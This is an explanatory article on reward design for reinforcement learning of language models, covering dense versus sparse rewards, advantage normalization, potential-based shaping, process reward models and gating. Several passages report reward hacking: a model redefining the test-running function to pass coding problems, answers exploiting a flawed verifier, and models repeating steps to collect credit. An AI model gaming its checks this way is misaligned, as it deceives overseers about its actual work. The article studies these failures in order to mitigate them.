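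In this case, the correction strengthened the proxy, which was the length reward. The version that amplified both positive and negative advantages produced the fewest overlong answers with all three models after 50 steps, but with two of the models it also had the lowest accuracy of any method compared. A correct answer that was too long got a negative length advantage, which the correction made more negative. The version that amplified only positive advantages lost less accuracy. A trainer who uses this kind of correction to protect accurate judgment should therefore check which reward is sparser, because the formula favors the sparser reward whether or not it is more accurate.

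### A tiny bonus when every attempt fails

A small reward can also dominate training when the main reward is uninformative. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied this in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which an agent earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because this reward was sparse, Wang added a bonus for predicting the agent's next observation. At every step, the agent described where it expected to be and what it expected to find, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus was the change in this score since the previous step, multiplied by 0.1.

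Over a whole attempt, the changes in score add up to the last score minus the first, so the total bonus is at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The bonus resembles *potential-based shaping*, which rewards progress without changing which policy is best, but that guarantee doesn't apply when the agent's own predictions determine the score.

Normalization can remove the effect of the small weight. Suppose four attempts all fail, and their total prediction bonuses before weighting are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

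| Bonus before weighting | Reward at weight 0.1 | Advantage | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 1.34 | 0.008 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.45 | 0.004 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | −1.34 | 0.002 | −1.34 |

The advantages don't change, just as they don't when a pass is worth 10 instead of 1. If the failing attempts differ only in a bonus sᵢ with weight w,

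(w × sᵢ − w × mean of s) / (w × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

and w cancels. If one of the four attempts had succeeded and earned 10, the standard deviation would have been about 4.3. The 0.02 difference between two failing attempts at weight 0.1 would then have changed their advantages by only 0.005.

The weight cancels out only when the attempts differ mainly in their bonuses. Wang's agents also lost 0.1 for each invalid action. If the first attempt in the table had included an invalid action, its advantage would have been about −1.5 at weight 0.1 and −1.7 at weight 0.01, and the other three advantages would also have changed with the weight. At the smaller weight, the update would mostly have discouraged invalid actions rather than encouraged good predictions.

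The effect was larger in Wang's software than in this example. The program treated every step as a separate sample, so with four attempts of up to 50 steps each, it normalized up to 200 numbers together. Among 200 numbers, one outlier can get an advantage of up to 14, compared with 1.5 in a group of four under the same formula. In groups where every attempt failed, Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction.

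### Eleven collapses and a rescue

With the bonus in place, the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose to 34.4% at training step 25, then fell to zero by step 85. In the end, the model predicted its observations perfectly but used all 50 steps of every attempt without completing a task. Wang compares this to the *dark room problem* in philosophy, the question of why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room.

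All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the usual normalization collapsed, across three model sizes and groups of 4 to 16 attempts. In a separate synthetic environment where the agent rarely succeeded anyway, training stalled instead. Wang also tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend as the weight increased, and final success was at most 1% with each weight.

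As the agent succeeded less often, more groups contained only failures, so the bonus had its full effect in more of the updates and the agent's success rate fell further.

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from changing one part of the training at a time. The table gives the average success rate over the last six tests during training.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
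|---|---|
| No bonus, usual normalization | 49.5% |
| Bonus, usual normalization | 1.0% |
| Bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Bonus, usual normalization, groups with only failures removed | 39.6% |
| Bonus and task reward normalized separately | 31.2% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, but the bonus brought no benefit, since an agent trained with neither the bonus nor the division did just as well. Removing the groups with only failures also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each step. Normalizing each reward separately, as in GDPO, avoided a collapse too, but on a larger final test both runs that used this method scored below comparable agents trained without the bonus.

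Preventing the collapse worked better than trying to reverse it. When Wang removed the division after the collapse, the agent didn't recover. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero also failed if the decline had already begun, but an agent that lost the bonus during its early improvement finished at 40.1%. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, better rewards also came too late to undo what a model had already learned.

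Wang also replaced the prediction bonus with equally variable random noise that the agent couldn't control. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't fail completely. So noise alone does harm, as the apples did in Hung and colleagues' experiments. The complete failure seems to have required a bonus that the agent could learn to earn.

### How far the result extends

The collapse depended on the training method. A method that compares individual steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation also collapsed. PPO and two other methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation did not collapse with the same bonus. These comparisons used one run each.

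A small bonus can also take over without a group of complete failures. In WebShop, the simulated online store, partial scores kept such groups from forming, but the bonus still failed. In the smaller version of the store, success was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the bonus but without the division. The task scores probably varied too little within a group to outweigh the differences in the bonus.

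All of Wang's main comparisons use one family of models, one agent framework and one design of prediction bonus, and most of the experiments on the mechanism use a single run. The algebra applies to any bonus, but it shows only that a small weight doesn't limit the bonus's influence when the bonus is the main difference between attempts, not that every such bonus is harmful. If maintainers' approvals were the small reward, the same cancellation would increase their influence when every attempt got the same test result.

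Removing the division can also harm training. Liu and colleagues tried it in a tool-calling experiment where the correctness reward could vary by six points and the format reward by one. Over five runs, the trained models never produced the correct format on the benchmark, compared with 76.3% of the time under ordinary GRPO. They attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the division had increased the effect of the format reward in groups with similar correctness scores. If so, the same amplification that harmed Wang's agents helped the models trained with ordinary GRPO learn the format.

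### Partial credit for one component

A dense reward can improve one part of a system at the expense of the whole. In *ACE-SQL*, Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries in two stages. The model first acted as a retriever, selecting the columns the query would need, and then as a generator, writing the query using only those columns. The generator's reward was sparse because it came only when the query returned the right result.

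They compared two rewards for the retriever. The sparse reward required an exact match with the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The dense reward gave partial credit:

reward = share of a successful set that the retriever selected − 0.5 × share of its selection that had never led to a correct query

If a successful set has five columns and the retriever selects four of them and nothing else, it gets a reward of 0.8. But if the missing column connects two tables, the generator may be unable to write a correct query.

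| Retriever's reward | Correct queries from the full system | Correct queries when another model used the retriever's columns |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Dense | 62.1% | 62.3% |
| Sparse | 65.3% | 64.2% |

With the dense reward, the retriever improved slightly but the full system got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the retriever settled on selections that were nearly complete. They also found that for much of training, the retriever contributed about twice as much to each update as the generator did. Because both roles used the same parameters, frequent updates for selecting columns could interfere with learning to write queries. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that normalizing advantages separately for each role, as the trainer did here, still favors the reward that varies more often.

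The benchmark has 1,534 questions, so the 1.5-point drop is only about 23 questions and could be partly chance. The 3.2-point gap between the dense and sparse rewards is more convincing, although the experiment used only one model, with 8 billion parameters. The two rewards differed in both how often they varied and their criteria, since only the dense one gave credit for incomplete sets. The comparison therefore can't separate the harm done by frequent updates from the harm done by an inaccurate reward.

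### A dense signal that the sparse reward overpowered

A dense signal doesn't always have more influence than a sparse one. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined a yes-or-no reward for the final answer with *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher model. The teacher was a fixed copy of the original model, with the correct answer added to its input. The teacher provided a target for every token, while the reward gave every token in an answer the same advantage.

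The sparse reward overpowered the dense signal. Across 12 combinations of model and task, its contribution to the update was on average between 1,400 and 13,000 times as large as the teacher's. The model sometimes moved further from the teacher's predictions even though training was supposed to bring it closer. If α is the weight of the teacher's signal and κ is how many times larger the reward's contribution is, a small update moves the model away from the teacher when

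cos φ < −α / ((1 − α) × κ)

Here φ is the angle between the two contributions. Its cosine is −1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. With equal weights and κ at 5,000, the reward undoes the teacher's effect if the cosine is below −0.0002, so even a very slight conflict is enough.

The teacher's signal also shrinks as the model comes to agree with the teacher, whereas group normalization restores the reward to full strength in every group where the scores differ. The update comes from the teacher's signal alone only when every answer in a group gets the same score. To judge a signal's influence, the trainer therefore needs to know how large its contributions are as well as how often it is available.

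Balancing the two signals' sizes with a single weight didn't solve the problem. With κ at 5,000, the teacher's signal has to get 5,000 times the reward's weight, which leaves the reward about 0.02% of the total and nearly turns it off. Jiang and colleagues instead rescaled both signals at each token and tried two ways of handling tokens where the teacher's signal opposed the reward. One method dropped the teacher's signal there, and the other reduced it gradually. After 500 steps on school mathematics problems, a small model trained with these methods earned average rewards of 0.81 and 0.87, while simple mixing and automatic balancing both ended at zero.

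The sparse reward alone also ended close to zero, at 0.003, so conflict with the teacher can't be the whole reason for the collapses. The researchers also ran a more direct test on the tokens where they had predicted a conflict. A single update with either signal alone made the model's chosen token slightly more likely, but an update with both made it less likely. If small updates simply added together, the combined update should also have made the token more likely. The test confirms that mixing the signals can do harm, but opposing pushes alone don't explain how.

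## When rewards for partial progress help and when they mislead

A reward for success alone gives no direction to a learner that never succeeds. Suppose an agent must make 20 yes-or-no choices in a row and get every one right. If it guesses, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the last. If each right choice before the first mistake earned a point, half of the attempts would earn at least one, and the agent could learn the choices one after another. Dense rewards like these can make *exploration*, the problem of finding good behavior to reinforce, much easier.

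A score for partial progress is itself a proxy, however, so it can also teach the agent something other than the task.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed hand-shaping from animal trainers and call their version *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, according to a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in a lecture on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

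A hypothetical example shows why circling earned more reward than riding to the goal. If the agent earns one point for each meter it gets closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away, each lap of a circle with a 30-meter radius earns about 60 points. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 meters away earns 1,000 points once, so the agent earns more by circling 17 times.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

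The obvious repair is to take points away when the agent moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, developed this into a general rule, *potential-based shaping*. The trainer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher the closer the agent is to success. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

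When γ is 1, the bonus equals the change in potential. For example, three situations, A, B and C, could have potentials of 0, 3 and 6. The agent loses one point at every step. It can go from C to the goal, which earns 100 points, or back to A.

| Step | Cost | Naive bonus for moving forward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | 6 − 3 = +3 |
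| C to A | −1 | 0 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| Whole loop | −3 | +6 | 0 |

Each loop earns a net three points under the naive bonus, so an agent with enough time scores higher by circling than by going to the goal. The potential-based rule makes each loop lose three points.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over three steps, with discounting, the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

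Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* and only the first and last potentials remain. Over n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The cancellation depends on the γ in the rule. If γ is 0.9 and the trainer pays the plain change in potential, the loop still earns a bonus, because the loss of 6 comes last and discounting shrinks it the most:

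3 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.84

With the γ included, the three bonuses are 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and their discounted sum is zero.

### What the guarantee covers

If the potential is zero when an attempt ends, the bonuses from any situation s onward add up to −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. Shaping changes the value of every action in that situation by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. The potential can be any function of the situation, even a badly chosen one.

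*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy look best unless the trainer knows more about the environment. Another kind of bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the trainer has to show that it is.

The requirement that the potential end at zero is easy to overlook. If the potential is the share of a project's tests that currently pass, a coding agent that stops when 80% pass keeps a bonus of 0.8 unless the trainer sets the final potential to zero, which takes the bonus back. An agent that keeps the bonus has a reason to stop in whatever situation scores highest. Wang's prediction bonus, which ruined the agents' performance in the household tasks, also let each agent keep its last score.

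The guarantee does not cover how the agent reaches the best policy or how long that takes. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that estimate the return from every action in every situation. The first gets potential-based bonuses, while the second gets none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, and if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a situation, they also behave alike.

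This kind of shaping therefore changes where the agent starts, and its value depends on the trainer's initial guess. When all the initial estimates are too low, the first action the agent tries can end up with a higher estimate than the untried ones, so the agent may keep repeating it. Wiewiora points out that the time needed to find a goal can then grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. When the estimates are too high and the environment has no randomness, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent moves on to others and the time grows much more slowly.

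The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would get from each situation. With that potential, the agent would only have to look one step ahead. But as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out, a trainer who knew these returns would already have solved the task. The paper's method uses the agent's current estimates instead.

Ng and colleagues used rougher guesses in their own experiments. In one, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

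Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags it has collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The agent earns something for each flag, but only because it collects the flags once.

### Why safe shaping does little for a whole-attempt score

The same cancellation that makes potential-based shaping safe also limits its use with methods such as GRPO, which compare the total rewards of whole attempts. If γ is 1 and the final potential is zero, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every total. All the attempts start from the same prompt, so this amount is the same for each and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

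A model whose attempts all fail therefore still learns nothing. Shaping can help a method such as temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates during an attempt and so responds to each bonus when it arrives. A model that learns only from whole-attempt scores needs some partial credit to remain at the end of the attempt. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same, so the trainer has to rely on the quality of the partial score.

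### Scores for each step of reasoning

For mathematical reasoning, developers often get partial scores from a *process reward model*, which judges each step of a solution. An *outcome reward model* instead gives one score to the finished solution.

In an early comparison on school math word problems, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that training on final answers produced about as many right answers as training on human judgments of steps, and needed fewer labels. But good reasoning required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best system cut the share of wrong final answers from 16.8%, the previous best result, to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, it cut the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, an improvement that checking only final answers would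 have missed.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A process reward model, trained on step-level judgments, and an outcome reward model, trained on final answers, each chose the best of 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model. The two models had different training data, which may explain part of the gap, though a smaller, better-matched comparison also favored step-level judgments.

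Human labels for every step are expensive. Yang and colleagues describe cheaper labels that come from letting a model continue from each step several times, as in VinePPO. These labels are often worse than human ones, because a model may recover from a wrong step and still get the right answer, or make a mistake after a correct one.

Reward models trained on finished answers don't solve the problem either, because they score unfinished text inaccurately, as Yuan and colleagues' critic did. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, instead divides the score of a finished answer among its parts using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory. Each part's credit is the average change in score when it is added to the parts already included, over every possible order. The credits add up to the whole score, but calculating them still requires the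 reward model to score unusual text, because some of the answers have parts missing.

### The sum of the scores or the lowest score

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to select among finished solutions. Training a model on the scores is riskier, because it can learn to write whatever kind of step scores well. The result then depends on how the trainer combines the scores.

If the trainer adds them up, as reinforcement learning normally does, longer answers can earn more simply because they have more steps.

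| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps, each scoring 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Nine trivial steps, each scoring 0.9, and one wrong step scoring 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.1 |

The padded, wrong solution's total is more than twice the other solution's. As with the bicycle riding in circles, each restatement of an obvious fact earns another point without bringing the solution closer. Rewarding changes in the score, as RUDDER does, would avoid this because the changes add up to only the difference between the final and starting scores.

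In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) value each reasoning step by the lowest score from that point on, rather than the sum of the scores, so trivial steps cannot make up for a wrong one. In their experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost immediately. Models trained with the minimum performed about as well at reasoning as models trained on final-answer checks, after 30% as many training steps. Their best model, which also got 10% of its rewards from final-answer checks, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

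Rewarding the minimum score can also be exploited. An answer that consists of one obviously true sentence has a lowest score of 0.9 too, so without a reward for the right answer, training gives a model little incentive to attempt the difficult steps. The final-answer checks supply that reward.

Most developers still use a single reward at the end. Yang and colleagues describe the typical arrangement in 2026 as a reward of zero for every intermediate token, followed by one score from an answer check or a reward model. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in 2025, reported trying process reward models without success. They found steps hard to define and judge, and they expected a learned judge to encourage *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

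### Learning an answer that the model rarely gives

Three experiments from 2026 tested a dense and a sparse reward on the same task. In all three, partial credit still counted at the end of the attempt, so the guarantees of potential-based shaping did not apply.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained several models to produce a 68-character version of the box-of-chocolates line from *Forrest Gump*. The sparse reward required the whole line and took off something for extra text. The dense reward depended on *edit distance*, the number of characters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one text into another:

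reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

The measure was how often each model produced the line.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made little difference to the model that started at 3.5%, which needed about 40 training steps before it began to improve with the sparse reward. It made a large difference to the model that started at 0.5%, but none to the model that had not produced the line once in 10,000 tries. One likely reason it failed for that last model is that a sentence can share more characters with the line without being any closer to it in the model's internal representation, so a model that never comes near the line may learn only to write text of similar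 length and spelling.

A drawback of the dense reward is that near misses earn almost full credit. A model that leaves off the last word is four characters short and still gets 1 − 4/68 ≈ 0.94. Clay and colleagues also trained versions of the models that had practiced the line beforehand. The practiced version of Qwen3-1.7B finished with fewer exact matches under the dense reward than under the sparse one, which they attribute to the credit for near misses.

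Their second task was a single competition problem. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 for which

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). One factor gives 51 pairs and the other 67, but both include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117.

A larger language model checked each solution for five milestones, such as finding the relation between x and y, which added 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 to the reward. The right answer received a total reward of 1. An answer of 118, which counts the zero pair twice, received 0.6. Success was measured as the share of 128 attempts that gave the right answer.

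| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced the answer beforehand | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained beforehand to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit took the unmodified model from near failure to near-complete success. Some of its solutions combined partial steps into valid routes other than the one the researchers had used to prepare the practiced version.

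In the last row, the model that avoided the answer never got it right, but its average dense reward rose to about 0.6. That is the most a solution could earn without the right answer, since the five milestones add up to 0.60 and an answer of 118 earns the same. Clay and colleagues see this as evidence that the model relearned the intermediate steps. The result also means that a rising reward curve can hide a complete failure at the task.

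The researchers had designed the milestones to make stopping early unattractive. With equal credit of 0.15 each, a model that reached three milestones would have 0.45. If it continued and ran out of space before giving a final answer, a penalty of 0.5 would cut its reward to zero. When the only possible outcomes of continuing are the right answer and an unfinished solution, continuing increases the model's expected reward only if its chance of success is above 45%. With the increasing weights, three milestones are worth 0.20, so the threshold falls to 20%. The researchers also subtracted 0.3 from wrong solutions that repeated themselves, because models often repeat early steps to collect credit.

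Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that a model almost never shows. Their results support this for starting rates between about 0.3% and 4%, but every model that started at zero stayed there. The mathematics result also comes from a single problem, used for both training and testing, and someone had to work out its milestones in advance. As with the FrontierCode criteria, an accurate partial score required careful human judgment before training began.

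### Putting a document back in order

*Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a task that a program can generate from any long document. The program removes two, four, six or eight paragraphs and shuffles them, and the model must put each one back in its place. The documents averaged 49,000 tokens. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. The dense reward also gave credit for the share of paragraphs in the right place, as long as the model used each paragraph exactly once.

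A model that guesses the order of eight paragraphs is right once in 40,320 attempts, so the sparse reward would almost always be the same for every attempt in a group of eight attempts. But random orders differ in how many paragraphs are in the right place, so the dense reward would vary within nearly every group.

Xiao and colleagues measured the benefit on RULER, a separate benchmark of long-text tasks. Training with the dense reward raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.8 to 67.1 and that of Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a model designed for very long inputs, from 68.9 to 72.2. The sparse reward worked about as well for Llama but much less well for Qwen. Xiao and colleagues suspect that training became unstable because successes were rare, but they did not test this.

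The order of the training examples may have helped the models learn from the sparse reward. They began with two missing paragraphs, where a guess is right half the time, and moved on to eight. In a separate comparison using the dense reward, mixing the difficulties from the start lowered the final scores to 65.0 and 69.8. Starting with easy tasks therefore provides some of the same benefit as partial credit, without changing what counts as success.

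The partial score is also imperfect. If the right order is A, B, C, D, then B, A, C, D scores 0.5, but D, A, B, C scores zero even though it keeps three of the four paragraphs in the right sequence. A model that puts most of the story in sequence can therefore score lower than one that mixes up the beginning.

### Partial credit in a task with a loophole

A denser reward might also reduce reward hacking, since a model that gets some reward for honest work has less to gain from cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. The sparse reward required every test to pass, while the dense reward was proportional to the number of tests passed.

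The models began to hack slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack did not come later, but hacking took somewhat longer to spread. In the end, the models hacked about as much as they did without the dense reward, and their honest performance was only slightly better.

Wong and colleagues attribute the slower spread to the smaller advantage that the first 50 hacks received. If one attempt in a group of 16 earns full marks by hacking and the other 15 earn nothing, the hack's advantage is √15 ≈ 3.87. If seven of the others earn half marks, its advantage falls to about 2.36. Partial credit weakens the push toward hacking only when honest attempts earn different scores. If all 15 earned half marks, the average would rise, but normalization would restore the hack's advantage to 3.87.

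Even at 2.36, the hack remains the best attempt in the group. Partial credit doesn't remove the loophole, and on problems the model can rarely solve, a hack that earns full marks still scores higher than an honest attempt that earns partial credit.

### The conditions for useful partial credit

The case for partial credit depends first on how often the model already succeeds. With eight attempts per group, a success-only reward can distinguish between attempts in about 25% of groups when the success rate is 3.5%, but in only 4% when it is 0.5%. This fits the difference between the Qwen models that learned the film line from the sparse reward and those that mostly didn't. A trainer with enough computing power could use larger groups instead of partial credit. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 256 attempts has a 72% chance of containing a success. Once successes are common, partial credit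 helps exploration less, and its errors matter more.

A partial score also has to be faithful, meaning that work with a higher score should be more likely to lead to full success. Zhang describes simulated robots that were rewarded for reducing their straight-line distance to a target. A robot two meters from its target but behind a wall may have to walk thirty meters around, and its reward falls as soon as it sets off. Zhang's method replaces straight-line distance with distances learned from the routes the robot has already taken. This improved the robots' performance, but training took about twice as long unless it used shortcuts.

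The retriever in ACE-SQL had a similar problem with nearly complete sets of columns. A trainer can look for such errors before training by letting the model continue from both high-scoring and low-scoring partial work. If the high-scoring work doesn't lead to success more often than the low-scoring work, the score is a poor guide.

Partial credit does the most harm when a model can keep earning it after progress on the task has stopped. The bicycle could earn points without limit, and a model with summed step scores could earn them for as long as it kept writing. A cap prevents this, but it does not help a stalled model make progress. Suppose every attempt by the coding agent passes 19 of 20 tests, and the last test requires a different design. Credit for each test then gives every attempt the same score and an advantage of zero. If one attempt starts on the new design and passes only ten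 tests before it runs out of time, its advantage is negative, and training makes the agent less likely to try that design again.

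## Letting the accurate judgment decide

Rewarding the stalled agent for each test it passed discouraged it from trying a new design, because the test count alone determined which behavior training reinforced. A trainer who also has accurate judgments can use those to decide what to reinforce and give the quick score a smaller role, such as choosing between attempts that got the same verdict.

### Ranking attempts within each verdict

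*Gating* scores every attempt with a good verdict above every attempt with a bad one, and uses the proxy only to rank attempts with the same verdict. The length reward that only correct answers could earn was a simple form of gating.

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, describe a gate for training on mathematics problems called HERO. An automatic checker compares each final answer with the reference answer, and a reward model scores the whole solution. The reward is

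wrong answer: −α + 2α × s
right answer: (1 − β) + 2β × s

Here s is where the solution's reward model score falls within its class, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With α and β at 0.05, wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05.

The following example compares this with adding the two scores, where a right answer is worth 1.

| Attempt | Proxy score | Plain sum | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
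|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 2 | −0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B, right | 3 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| C, wrong | 6 | 6 | 1.51 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| D, wrong | 2 | 2 | −0.90 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The plain sum reinforces the wrong answer C most strongly and discourages the right answer A. A smaller weight on the proxy would fix this group, but the problem could return in a group with more widely spread proxy scores. The gate keeps the right answers ahead whatever the proxy's scale, as long as α + β is below 1.

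Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems of each kind. The first number in the table is the average score on four tests with easily checked answers, and the second is the average on two tests that needed a language model to grade them.

| Training problems | Checker alone | Reward model alone | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
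| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Plain weighted sums did little better than the checker alone. With three weights, they scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests, while the gate scored 62.0.

Training on the reward model alone could also fail completely. On hard-to-check problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 training steps, while accuracy on a separate test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150. The 55.1 in the table must come from before this collapse, so the table understates how badly this training can fail.

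Most of the gate's benefit came from ranking the answers that the checker had rejected. One checker that Tao and colleagues tested on awkwardly formatted answers accepted none of the wrong ones but only 68.4% of the right ones. So some rejected answers are right, and a reward model can score them above the wrong ones.

The gate doesn't limit the proxy when every attempt gets the same verdict. If all four attempts are wrong, normalization magnifies their small differences in reward, as it did with the tiny bonus that ruined Wang's agents. Tao and colleagues consider it an advantage that the model can still learn from such groups, but the proxy then has to be reasonably accurate when comparing wrong attempts too.

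Work from 2026 supports gating, though the effects are modest. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) describes a reward model that scores problem-solving strategies and a gate that withholds this reward when the answer is wrong. Without the gate, accuracy peaked in the second pass through the training data and fell in the third. The gate helped most on the hardest problems, but its average benefit was only about one percentage point. *VeriGate* (2026) extends gating to scores for individual steps. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), the measured usefulness of a piece of reasoning determines the sign of the reward, so a higher score from the reward model raises the reward for reasoning that helped and lowers it for reasoning that did harm.

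How well a gate works depends on how accurate its judgments are. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the share of answers that passed a flawed check rose from 69.5% to 99.4% during training, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. At the start, 56.2% of the answers that passed exploited the flaw, so training had many such answers to reinforce. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a checker's errors did no harm when they left the ranking of attempts unchanged.

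Gating also requires a judgment on every attempt. HERO's checker provides one instantly, but a maintainer who reviews one change in fifty leaves the other forty-nine unclassified.

### Capping the proxy

A *constraint* limits how much training can optimize the proxy. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, overoptimization gets predictably worse the more training optimizes a proxy, so a proxy may be useful up to a certain score and harmful beyond it.

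Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 that trainers find this score, the *proxy point*, and stop there. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model. The researchers first trained models to maximize the proxy without restraint and compared the results with the scores of a more trusted "gold" model. After several such runs, they chose the most cautious estimate of the proxy point, c. The final training run then maximizes

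−(distance from the starting model) + μ × (proxy score − c)

The program raises the weight μ when the average proxy score is below c and lowers it when the score is above c. If μ reaches zero, the only remaining pressure pulls the model back toward its starting version.

This uses accurate judgment to decide when to stop, but not to decide which attempts to reinforce before then. A model can reach an average score of 6 by scoring 6 on every prompt, or by cheating to score 12 on half of them and scoring zero on the rest. The trainer also has to judge at least one full trial run, and the stopping point on the proxy may differ for another model or set of prompts.

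A trainer can instead put the constraint on the accurate signal, for example by maximizing passed tests while keeping approvals above 80%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) analyzes training with such minimum thresholds. In its setup, learned reward models measure both the main goal and the thresholds, so a model could meet every threshold according to the reward models while people's actual approval fell. The threshold protects the accurate signal only if people keep supplying fresh judgments.

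### Correcting an average with a random sample

When people can judge only a few attempts, those judgments can still correct the proxy's average error. Suppose a program scores N attempts with the proxy, and people judge a separate random sample of n attempts that the proxy also scores. The corrected estimate of the average judgment is

mean proxy score on the N attempts + mean of (judgment − proxy score) on the n attempts

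If the proxy averages 0.60 and the judgments in the sample are on average 0.15 lower than the proxy's scores, the estimate is 0.45. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*.

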